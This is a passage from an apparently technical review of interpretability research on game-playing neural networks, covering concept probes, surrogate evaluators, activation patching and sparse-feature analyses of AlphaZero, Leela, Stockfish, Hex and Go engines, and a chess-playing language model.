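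This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint that McGrath and colleagues examined this way, so they had not picked it from many for its striking pattern. The outliers also lay close together in a map of the activations, which suggests that AlphaZero represents them similarly. But the outliers are a tiny, extreme sample, and the researchers expect many other errors to be simply failures of the probe.

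Pending captures should also cause errors in the value formula. When White is about to recapture, the formula's material term would count White as nine points down, while AlphaZero's value head would not if it has accounted for the recapture. Part of what the formula leaves unexplained will then be ordinary tactics that any club player could see.

### Readable substitutes for an evaluator

Researchers also measure how much human concepts can explain by building an evaluator from them, called a surrogate model, and checking how closely it matches a strong engine. Recent surrogate models use language models to write the concepts as short programs, so they don't depend on Stockfish 8's list.

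Press and Golubev collected 100,000 good positions, which Stockfish evaluated as 1.25 to 2.5 pawns better for the side to move, and 100,000 bad ones, which it evaluated as worse by the same margin. The side to move was ahead in material in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. A surrogate that classified a position as good whenever the side to move was ahead in material, and as bad otherwise, would be right for 78% of the positions. This is quite high for one concept, though the sample leaves out balanced positions, where material would help less.

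They also built evaluators from sets of ten yes-or-no motifs, each with a weight fitted to Stockfish's scores. They tested each evaluator on pairs of continuations from the same position, checking whether it gave a higher score to the one that began with Stockfish's best move. Evaluators whose motifs generalized better to new positions did so more often.

Their results on individual moves suggest that choosing the right concept is a large part of the difficulty. They scored each motif by its accuracy on the worst of three groups of unseen positions. The best language model's motifs averaged 0.30. Picking the best motif for each case from all eight models' selections raised the average to 0.66. That figure is too optimistic because picking this way requires knowing the test answers, but it means that a fitting motif often existed and the selection method missed it.

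In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) combine such programs in decision trees, which allows for interactions between features. One of their methods finds the branch with the largest total error and asks a language model for a feature that would separate the positions there. A feature can then matter in one branch and be absent from another. For example, king safety could count only while the queens are on the board. They report accuracy often competitive with neural networks on chess evaluation, images and text.

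The result is only partly readable, because each feature may be clear, but a single chess model can contain up to 50,000 lines of code, plus the trees that combine the features. The model was not meant to reproduce AlphaZero's values, so we can't draw definite conclusions about AlphaZero from its accuracy. Press and Golubev likewise state that their score doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning.

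### Stockfish with and without its human formula

For several years, Stockfish could run with either its handcrafted formula or a neural network, which allows a direct comparison of the two. According to the project's wiki, as quoted in a Lichess post, the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker. A gap of that size means that the neural network version would score about 81% in a match between them.

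*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* measures the gap between Stockfish's neural network and its handcrafted formula by how much search each needs. The researchers adjusted the number of positions Stockfish 15.1 could search until it scored evenly, over at least 1,000 games, against Leela searching 400. Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions with the neural network and 4.1 million with the formula, about 50 times as many. Enough search can therefore compensate for the formula's weaknesses, at least up to that level of play.

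According to *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish's first network learned to reproduce search scores that came from the handcrafted evaluation formula. A network trained this way can do better than the formula by learning how positions usually turn out a few moves later, even though the scores rest on human concepts. The network's improvement over the formula therefore doesn't show that it has concepts unknown to the people who wrote the formula. The improvement was large enough to outweigh a serious loss of speed, since the network nearly halved Stockfish's search depth, according to *Neural Networks for Chess*.

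Stockfish's developers kept the old human-written formula for five releases, partly because they hoped its terms could serve as extra inputs to the network or help the search. In *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the formula's deletion, they report that this did not work, even though they considered the formula probably the best of its kind. One likely reason is that the network had already learned whatever was useful in those terms. If so, the formula adds little to the network, but it could still explain either most of the network's output or only a small part of it.

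Playing strength cannot be converted into a share of explained variance, because a surrogate can explain nearly all of the variation in an engine's values and still play much worse than the engine. Suppose the engine's values have a standard deviation of 0.5 across positions, and the surrogate predicts them with an r² of 0.95. Its typical error is still about 0.11, so if the best two moves in a position differ by 0.02, it may well rank the wrong one higher. The problem is less severe than this comparison implies, since errors on similar positions partly cancel.

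### What a large remainder would mean

If human concepts left half of AlphaZero's value estimate unexplained, ideas unknown to people would be only one possible reason. The unexplained half would also include the effects of pending captures, interactions between concepts, human concepts missing from the list, and human concepts that Stockfish's programmers defined badly.

Some of the unexplained part of the value estimate would be the network's own mistakes, which even a concept that described good chess perfectly would not predict. For example, a position and the position after its best move should have exactly opposite values, because the turn passes to the other player. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* found that without search, Leela's values were off by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of 400,000 middlegame positions. With a search of 1,600 positions, this fell to 0.06%.

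A small remainder would also be easy to misread, because its size depends heavily on which positions are sampled. Suppose half the positions in a sample have a decisive material advantage and values of 0.9 or −0.9, while the other half have level material and values that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. A formula that uses only material could explain 90% of the total variance but none of the variance among the level positions, which are the ones a strong player would want explained. Even a formula that closely matched the network's values in every kind of position would not prove that the network computes them from the concepts in the formula.

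A useful experiment would fit several surrogates to the same network's values and compare them on new positions. Leela is a suitable subject because its networks are public. The figures below are invented.

| What predicts the network's value | r² |
|---|---|
| A weighted sum of Stockfish's terms, passed through tanh | 0.60 |
| The same terms combined by decision trees | 0.70 |
| The same trees, with the terms calculated after pending captures | 0.80 |
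| The value head of a second network from a separate training run | 0.95 |

With these results, interactions would account for 0.10 of the variance and pending captures for another 0.10. A further 0.05 would be specific to the first network, leaving 0.15 that the two networks share and the surrogates miss. Researchers could then show strong players the positions with the largest errors, turn the players' explanations into new features and fit the trees again. Running longer searches before computing the terms would show how much of the rest comes from calculating moves ahead. Any variance still unexplained after both steps would be the best candidate for concepts that people lack. The researchers should also report results separately for positions with level material.

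The trees need a control because, with enough features, a flexible surrogate could infer the position of every piece and learn to evaluate the board directly. A high r² would then have little to do with the human concepts. Training the same trees on an equal number of arbitrary board features would show how much of their accuracy comes from the concepts.

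## Whether the findings hold in Go, Hex and other chess engines

Most of the evidence for human concepts in self-taught networks comes from AlphaZero's chess network. If those concepts result from the game and the training method, other strong chess networks should contain them too, and networks for other games should contain the concepts of those games.

### Leela and small-board chess

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated part of the AlphaZero study using Leela Chess Zero. They took 12 versions from different stages of training, all from an older family of Leela networks with AlphaZero's 20-block design. They probed every block for eight concepts, including check, doubled pawns, a material lead and threats to either queen.

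The results looked very similar to AlphaZero's. Check became readable first and threats to the queens soon afterwards, while pawn concepts were strongest in the earlier blocks. Different people trained these networks in a separate run, so the original result was probably not specific to DeepMind's system. But the researchers judged the similarity from plots, and they tested only eight concepts, compared with 209 in the original study.

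Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained networks by self-play on 4×5 and 6×6 boards. On the smaller board, a material lead became readable first, then threats to the opponent's queen, then mate threats. Check, a concept every beginner learns, stayed hard to read throughout training. The network still played competently, drawing almost all its games against itself, which is the correct result with best play. Those draws don't prove that it would defend well against every opponent.

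The 6×6 network did come to represent check, as AlphaZero did. The researchers suggest that check mattered less on the 4×5 board because so few moves are legal there. On the 6×6 board, probes could read material and mate threats before training began, so the high scores for those two concepts at the end of training are weak evidence that the network learned them.

### Stockfish's network

Stockfish's shallow network, NNUE, differs more from AlphaZero's. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared NNUE with the handcrafted evaluation in Stockfish 14.1. They fitted a weighted sum of the 13 handcrafted terms to NNUE's output on 100,000 positions, which provides the measure of fit that is missing for AlphaZero.

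They report that the terms explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's evaluations. But they also divided r² among the terms using Shapley values, the averaging method that Spinnato applied to chess pieces. These shares should add up to the r² of the whole formula:

| Term | Share of the network's variation | Share of the handcrafted score's variation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
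| Winnable (adjusts for endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| The other seven terms | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The total for the network is about 75%, which conflicts with the figure of less than 50%. Either way, at least a quarter of the variation is unexplained.

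King safety accounts for 9% of the variation in the handcrafted score but only 2% in the network's. In positions where the two evaluators disagreed about who was clearly better, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the handcrafted formula often exaggerated the danger of an immediate rook or queen attack on the king. The network's evaluations of these attacks were more realistic, so they conclude that it assesses king safety differently and better. A low score for Stockfish's king safety term is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't take king safety into account.

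The network was also better than the formula at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the formula would need a search to find. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that it learned this without a policy head, although the scores it trained on came largely from searches and so already reflected such tactics.

Every concept was easier to read with probes after the network's first hidden layer than with probes on its input. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly changed.

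### Whether a probe's accuracy shows how much a concept matters

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested whether a concept that is easy to read from the network is also important for play. They trained six versions of Stockfish's network, each time removing from the training data every position that contained a certain concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data.

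| Concept removed from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns are on dark squares | 1.8 (within the margin of error) |

The researchers invented the last concept because they expected it to be useless. Across the six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe on the normal network correlated at 0.69 with the Elo loss. With so few concepts, a correlation this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The probes also scored almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although removing the bishop pair lowered Elo by twice as many points.

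The drop in a probe's accuracy from the normal network to the one trained without the concept tracked the Elo loss more closely, with a correlation of 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes that were small neural networks. This method requires retraining the network, which takes little compute for Stockfish but would take a lot for AlphaZero. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing positions can also keep the network from learning other useful things.

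Linear probes can also miss information in a compact network. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a separate network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild it. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt position showed this more and more reliably. The 32 numbers still contained the information, but in a form the linear probe could not read. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore recommend more powerful probes, although these are more likely to compute a concept themselves.

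### Exact concepts in Hex

Many concepts in Hex have exact definitions, unlike king safety in chess. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides. There are no captures or draws. Players learn templates, arrangements with known consequences. In a bridge, for example, two pieces can connect through either of two empty cells, so if the opponent takes one, the player can take the other.

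In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style network for 9×9 Hex at 21 points in its training. They generated 2,500 boards for each of nine templates. Boards without the template had the same number of pieces, but the pieces that would have formed it were scattered so that a probe could not succeed by counting pieces.

The researchers also trained control probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged in the same way every time. These boards contain the same information as the originals, but the arrangement no longer means anything in Hex. They then subtracted the control probe's accuracy from the main probe's, so 90% accuracy on normal boards and 65% on rearranged ones would give a score of 25 percentage points. By this measure, the network encoded most of the templates.

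Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards for each template to test whether the network could use it. On each board, the opponent attacks the template and only the correct reply wins. By the end of training, the system passed these tests for all the templates that help a player connect. However, in every test the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so the system might pass just by blocking such chains, without using the template.

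The results for dead cells were worse. A dead cell cannot affect the outcome, whichever player fills it, so a person would never play there. The fully trained system still played in dead cells in 25% of the tests, and the concept was also harder to read with probes. A wasted move doesn't change the result if the game is already decided. Since training rewards only the result, it put little pressure on the network to learn a concept that people use mainly to avoid pointless moves.

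The system began to improve on the tests of play before the probes became more accurate, and the moves it chose with search improved before those chosen by the policy head alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept before the network learns it. If so, probing a network partway through training may underestimate what the whole engine can do.

### Go concepts from players' comments

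Go players place stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A group with one liberty left is in atari, and the opponent can capture it by filling that liberty. A move has sente if the opponent has to answer it, which lets the player keep the initiative. An eye is an empty space that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is alive because the opponent cannot fill both. Life and death is the problem of deciding which groups will survive.

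Many Go concepts are hard to program, so Tomlin, He and Klein took labels from human reviewers' comments (*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, 2022). They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contained 458,182 comments. For each of 30 common Go terms, the researchers trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position used the term. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board.

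One of the two probed networks had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at a fairly strong amateur level. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program trained by reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaGo Zero. The score below, ROC AUC, is the chance that, given a random position whose comment uses the term and another whose comment does not, the probe ranks the first one higher. Guessing gives 0.5.

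| Term | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki (a standard local sequence) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force (requiring an immediate response) | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were easier to predict than the ordinary words used as controls, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Scores for the imitation network and a second network, trained in a different way, had a correlation of 0.97. This might suggest that both networks found the same concepts, but it could also arise because some words are easier to predict from any representation of the board.

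Some of the low scores probably reflect noisy labels, since reviewers often leave an obvious atari unmentioned and discuss things that never happened in the game. The score for "atari" is only 0.69, even though the imitation network's input sorts stones by their number of liberties. When the researchers labeled their four patterns using rules instead of comments, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98. The high score for "joseki" may arise because joseki occur mostly early in the game, so a probe could predict the word fairly well just by detecting a nearly empty board.

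Tomlin and colleagues describe both systems as policy networks, so the study gives less evidence about how Go programs estimate who is winning. But a value head that shares most of its layers with the policy head, as in AlphaGo Zero, has access to the same information.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

In a ladder, the attacker puts a group in atari, the defender extends it, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the attacker captures the group. If one of the defender's stones lies in the ladder's path, the group can usually escape. This stone is called a ladder breaker, and it may be far from where the ladder starts.

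*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) investigates how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, detects ladder breakers. Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo's input includes precomputed information about ladders. The Leela Zero network has 40 blocks, each with 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board.

Du made 50 pairs of positions that were identical except for a ladder breaker. Without the breaker, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With the breaker, it gave 3.4%. Du then used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations from one position with those from another:

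effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

Each term is the average natural logarithm of the move's probability. The average is −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one. If patching gives −2.15, the effect is (−2.15 + 0.925) / (−3.375 + 0.925) = 50%.

Replacing only channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%. This changed just 1,805 numbers and lowered the typical probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Patching gives stronger evidence than probing because changing the channel changes the output.

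Even so, channel 118 does not represent ladders as a person would. Its activations looked almost the same after Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. The channel seems to record whether a defending stone lies in a certain direction, and other parts of the network have to compute whether this matters. The network also learned a separate detector for each of the four diagonal directions, although a person needs only one idea of a ladder because rotating the board makes no difference. Channel 118 covers one direction, and two of Du's collaborators found similar channels for the others.

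Du could not trace most of the computation. A set of 154 channels in particular blocks that help form the signal accounted for only a 31.5% effect. The network was also less accurate on ladders when the chase had just begun or was already long. Du thinks long ladders are rare in training because strong players seldom play them out.

The experiment measured the choice of move and did not test whether the ladder signal affects the value estimate. Du did examine the value head's weights and found that it takes evidence for each side from alternating points, in a checkerboard pattern. The rules of Go don't suggest such a pattern, and Du had no explanation for it.

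In the discussion of Du's article, an experienced Go player described an earlier network that was trained only to predict human moves, not results or scores, but still had a feature that closely resembled predicted territory. Finding a territory feature in a Go network therefore doesn't show that the network estimates who will win.

### Groups of stones in KataGo's estimate

Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) tried to explain a value network's output in terms of stones that act together. In *Explaining AlphaGo*, they trained additional networks to imitate ELF OpenGo's value network from only part of the board, then measured which nearby stones contributed to the effect of a move.

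Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People*, applied a more exact method to KataGo. They took the logarithm of White's odds of winning, v, and measured how it changed when they removed stones. For two stones a and b, the interaction is

I(a, b) = v(both) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither)

If the four values are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction is 0.5, so the stones together add 0.5 more to White's advantage than they add separately. The same approach extends to larger sets. The researchers also included "or" interactions, which take effect when at least one stone in the set is on the board.

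In each position, the study kept or removed each of ten chosen stones and left the others in place, which gave 1,024 possible boards. The full set of interactions reproduces the output on all of these boards by definition, so we would learn nothing about KataGo from a perfect match. More than 90% of the interactions were small, which is informative, but explaining a position still took about 100 to 250 interactions, too many for a player to learn from.

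The researchers therefore looked for smaller combinations that recur in many interactions and asked professional Go players to interpret them. The players agreed with several results. In one position, adding a white stone to a useful shape lowered the shape's score, and the players also considered that stone a wasted move.

Other results contradicted their understanding of the game. One combination of four stones scored 1.34 in White's favour, but replacing one stone with another changed the score to 1.71 in Black's favour. In an otherwise even position, these scores would correspond to White having about a 79% and a 15% chance of winning.

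Zhou and colleagues present such cases as possible new insights into Go. They could also be artefacts of removing stones, because the resulting boards may be unlike anything in KataGo's training. The researchers had to correct for one such artefact, since KataGo's estimate levels off when one side has many more stones than the other. The players were also co-authors, so their agreement is not an independent test.

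*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures tension between groups by combining KataGo's ownership predictions with the layout of the stones. This measure describes the position in terms a player can follow, but it doesn't show how KataGo arrived at its predictions. Press and Golubev's motif-finding method also works for Go.

### Encircling groups

Strong Go networks can badly misjudge a large group that forms a ring around other stones. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published programs that could exploit weaknesses in KataGo. According to a commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, one of them captures a large circular group before KataGo's evaluation reflects the danger. The attack also works to some extent against Leela Zero. An experienced player in the same discussion had found the same misjudgement in four independently trained networks, so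 it probably results from something these networks have in common.

One explanation is that the networks miscount liberties. People had already found positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was in atari. But KataGo's input includes liberty counts, so a simple miscount is less likely.

The experienced player thought the networks were more likely to be miscounting eyes. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points step by step. If a group forms a ring, part of the count could travel round it and be added again, making one eye look like two. Groups with two eyes are almost always safe in training games, whatever surrounds them, so the network would probably rate the group as alive, and its value estimate would be badly wrong. The player considered this hypothesis more likely than not to be roughly right.

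Probes on ordinary games would probably miss this problem. Tomlin and colleagues could predict their rule-based patterns, including eyes, almost perfectly, but a few ring-shaped groups among thousands of positions would hardly change the average accuracy. A researcher could find a readable, usually correct concept without discovering that it fails for a certain shape. Chess offers fewer opportunities for this kind of error because its pieces do not join into groups of unlimited size.

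Pairs of nearly identical positions would provide a better test. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 such pairs to test LoGos, a language model trained to play Go. The two positions in each pair differ only in the placement of one stone, but a certain move puts a group in atari in only one of them. The model gave the right answer for both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. When the move did give atari, its accuracy fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more.

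LoGos evaluates Go positions much less accurately than KataGo and works differently, so its errors do not explain the failure with encircling groups. Chen and colleagues also used KataGo, with search, to select the positions, so their results cannot show whether KataGo would pass the same test. The same design could test a value network directly, using pairs of positions in which a single stone determines whether an encircling group lives.

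### Where in the network concepts appear

In all three games, some concepts are easiest to read in earlier layers and others in later ones:

| Network | Earlier or middle layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Scores for many concepts level off after about block 10 of 20 | Scores for mate threats keep rising |
| Self-play network, 6×6 chess | Threats to the opponent's queen | Check |
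| AlphaZero-style network, Hex | Templates that help in the long run | Templates that win at once |
| Imitation network and ELF OpenGo, Go | Patterns defined by rules | Terms from players' comments |
| Leela Zero, Go | Ladder breakers, in the first five blocks of 40 | A close match to the final choice of move, after about block 30 |

Tomlin and colleagues interpret their result as a progression from simple patterns to abstract ideas. The Hex result suggests another explanation, because the same template is easiest to read in different layers depending on whether it wins immediately. Lovering and colleagues suggest that templates that win immediately may depend on more of the board, or may appear in later layers because they directly determine the next move. The link to the next move could also explain the Go result. Reviewers often discuss which move a player should have chosen, so their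 words may be easiest to predict from the layers where the network is choosing a move.

Board size can also affect how deep in a network a concept appears. In Leela Zero, information can travel at most two points per block in any direction, so it needs about nine blocks to cross a Go board but would need only four to cross a chessboard with the same filters. Du found that the ladder signal appears almost as soon as information about the breaker can reach the ladder. A concept may therefore appear late only because the stones or pieces it depends on are far apart.

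## Whether the networks use the concepts that probes find

A network can contain a concept that has no effect on its output. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ for attacking chances and h₂ for material, and the value head computes

v = tanh(0.8h₁)

A probe can read material from h₂ even though the value head ignores it. Schut and colleagues suggest that this could happen in AlphaZero. In their journal article, they also say that one limit of concept-based explanations is that it is hard to establish whether concepts cause a model's predictions.

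A network might hold information that a head doesn't use. Information that only an early block used can survive to the last block, and a concept in the last shared block may matter to only one of the two heads.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Ablation removes part of the activations, patching replaces it with the same part from another position, and steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction. In the toy network, a position with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3 gives these results:

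| Intervention | h₁ | h₂ | Output v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Ablate h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Ablate h₁ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Patch in h₁ from a position where it is −1 | −1 | 3 | −0.66 |
| Steer by adding 2 to h₂ | 1 | 5 | 0.66 |

In a real network the concept is spread over many activations, and the researcher has to estimate its direction, often with a probe. Errors in that estimate can make the network seem to use a concept that it doesn't. For example, if h₂ tracked material only roughly, and positions with extra material also tended to have attacking chances, a probe for material would put some weight on both h₁ and h₂. Steering along the probe's direction might then raise h₁ by 0.3 and the output from 0.66 to 0.78, even though the value head still doesn't use material.

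### Amplifying concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested whether their concept vectors affect AlphaZero's choice of move. They replaced the activations z at one layer with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

where v is the concept vector and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The fraction ‖z‖ / ‖v‖ gives the concept vector the same length as the activations. The number β then sets how large the concept's share should be, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move from the original activations towards the concept.

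The researchers used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles with 100 positions for each theme, such as knight outposts or open files. Solving each puzzle requires using its theme. They counted how often the policy head's highest-rated move was a listed solution, with and without amplification, and reported the relative change. For example, if AlphaZero solved 60 puzzles normally and 63 with amplification, the improvement would be 3/60, or 5%.

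Amplifying a theme's vector at layers 18 and 19, before the heads separate, and at layer 23, in the policy head, could improve performance on that theme's puzzles. Vectors that satisfied their inequalities better on test examples improved performance more. This is evidence that the vectors capture something that affects the choice of move, since amplifying a direction the network did not use would have made no difference.

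Stronger pushes lowered the score. On two themes that the researchers used to choose β, the score at layer 23 was 59.4% for β = 0.01 and 58.6% for β = 0.1, but it fell to 47.8% for β = 1 and 40.3% for β = 2.

Even at the best value, 0.01, the addition could matter because the concept vectors are sparse, which concentrates it in a few activations. With α = 0.1, the formula shrinks every activation by 10% and adds a vector 0.1% as long as the vector of original activations. If the whole addition went to one of the layer's 16,384 activations, that activation would rise by about 13% of the typical activation's size (0.001 × √16,384 = 0.128). The shrinking might itself change some moves, but it is the same for every vector, so it can't explain why better vectors helped more.

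It is less clear that each vector represents its own theme. Schut and colleagues found the vectors by contrasting lines that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, so a vector might partly represent the kind of move the search prefers and help with puzzles of any theme. Amplifying the open-file vector on knight-outpost puzzles would test this, but they report no such comparison. They also appear to have measured the improvement on all 100 puzzles of a theme, most of which they had used to find its vector.

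### Finding features without labels

Researchers can also let an algorithm propose the directions and interpret them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a larger network's activations h from a long list of features f, most of which must be zero at any one time:

f = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Df + d

Each column of D is one feature's direction. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied this method to an older convolutional version of Leela. The autoencoder had 2,048 features for the 256 activations on a square, used about 73 features at a time, and explained 81% of the variation in the activations.

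Poupart also trained the autoencoder on pairs of positions, one a few moves into a good line and the other from a worse line that began at the same point. The training encouraged one group of features to represent what the two positions shared and another to represent how they differed. One resulting feature seems to concern piece safety, and another seems to mark threats by rooks.

Poupart selected these examples by hand. Other features marked only the corner square a1 or responded to a single line of play. A linear probe on all the features barely separated good lines from worse ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.578, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing on equal numbers of each. The study includes no interventions, so it doesn't test whether Leela uses any of the features.

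Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went further with BT4, a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. Each of its layers contains an attention module, which moves information between squares, and a second module, which processes each square separately. The researchers trained a sparse replacement for every module. For the modules that process single squares, it computes

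z = TopK(Wx + b), ŷ = Dz + d

Here x is the module's input on one square, and z lists the activations of 16,384 features. TopK keeps only the 30 largest activations, and each of those features adds its own direction to the output ŷ. The replacement has to predict the module's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activations it was given. The replacement's features therefore describe what the module computes. The replacements for the attention modules also use 16,384 features, and they show how much each square contributed to a feature's activation on another square.

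The replacements explain more than 60% of the variance in every module's output, but the unexplained variance could reflect important computation.

### Checking features against the rules of chess

Lin and colleagues interpreted features by looking at the squares where they were most active, then wrote a rule for each interpretation and checked it on other positions. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active. The layers in the table run from 0 to 14.

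| What the rule tests | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square holds an opposing knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The square holds one of the player's own pawns | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An opposing rook defends the square along its rank | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The opposing queen threatens mate in one on the square | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A pawn can capture the opposing piece on the square | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
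| The player's queen or rook can give check on the square | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The square is the destination of the policy head's favourite move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The predicted value of the position is above 0.8 | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| The predicted value of the position is below −0.8 | 14 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

High precision is more impressive when the pattern is rare. If only 1% of squares fitted the rule about mate threats, a feature active at random would have 1% precision, so 67% would be a good result. The mate-threat feature's low recall suggests that it covers only certain mate threats and that other features cover the rest. Lin and colleagues offer this explanation for low recall in general.

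The rules don't always justify the names given to features. For example, the researchers call the layer 13 feature a "checkmate target", but their rule only tests whether the queen or rook could give check there.

The last two rows describe features that respond to the whole position and can be active on any square. They show that the last layer contains information about who is winning, which is expected because the value head reads from it. A rule check, like a successful probe, doesn't show that either head uses the feature.

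### A missed mate in one

To test use, Lin and colleagues steered individual features. If a feature has activation a and direction D, they changed the activations h at that point to

h̃ = h + α · a · D

Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution. A feature's effect on a move is the move's probability after the intervention minus its probability before. For each move, the researchers kept the features with the largest effects and linked those that influenced each other. They call the resulting map a reasoning pathway.

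Their main example is a position that BT4 gets wrong. White's queen on h3 can capture the pawn on h7 and give checkmate, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7, but Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. The policy head gives the mating move a probability of 28.75%, less than the 35.8% it gives to taking the knight with a pawn. Capturing on d7 with the queen gets 26.1%.

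| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Block three features from passing information from the bishop's square to h7 | 23.35% |
| Push against the same three features with α = −2 | 0.7% |
| Copy the "opponent's rook defends this square" activation from g7 to h7 | 9.32% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature at g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the real pawn from g2 | 91.7% |

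The copied activation is the most convincing case of a network using a recognisable concept. Copying it made the activations on h7 resemble those of a square the rook defends. If the rook did defend h7, the queen's capture there would not be mate. Consistent with this, the probability fell by two thirds. Later features also changed as one would expect. One that marks squares the queen could target fell to zero on h7, and the "checkmate target" feature there fell by 31.5%.

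The result for the bishop is harder to interpret. Blocking the information lowered the probability by only about five percentage points. The drop to 0.7% came from α = −2, which replaces each feature's contribution with its opposite. Lin and colleagues justify this stronger intervention by noting that several layers carry much the same information, so removing it in a few places leaves copies elsewhere. The directions of the three features are indeed very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Still, the 0.7% figure doesn't measure how much the network normally relies on these features.

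For the pawn on g2, the researchers could compare their intervention with removing the pawn from the board. Removing the feature raised the mating move to 90.6%, and removing the pawn raised it to 91.7%. Both changes also cut each of the other two moves to around 1% or less. This close agreement suggests that the intervention removed what the network stores about the pawn without disturbing much else.

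The pawn's large effect is well established in this position, but the reason a pawn so far from the mate should matter is not. Lin and colleagues think the network overvalues defence. The pawn makes White's queen seem protected and the position stable, they suggest, which leads the network towards cautious moves. Removing the pawn feature did reduce a feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But when the researchers suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, the mating move gained only 3.6%, whereas removing the pawn feature had added about 62 percentage points. A test of another link, concerning threats from Black's rook, changed the probability of taking the knight by about three percentage points.

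### Editing a board inside a language model

The clearest test of whether an intervention did what its author intended comes from language models rather than value networks. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models only to predict the next character in the move lists of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models never received the board position as input, so they had to infer it from the moves.

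Linear probes on the larger, 16-layer model identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained copy. Karvonen then found a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn on c2" direction from the activations, leaving the input list of moves unchanged. If the model used this record of the board, it should then choose moves that would be legal without the pawn.

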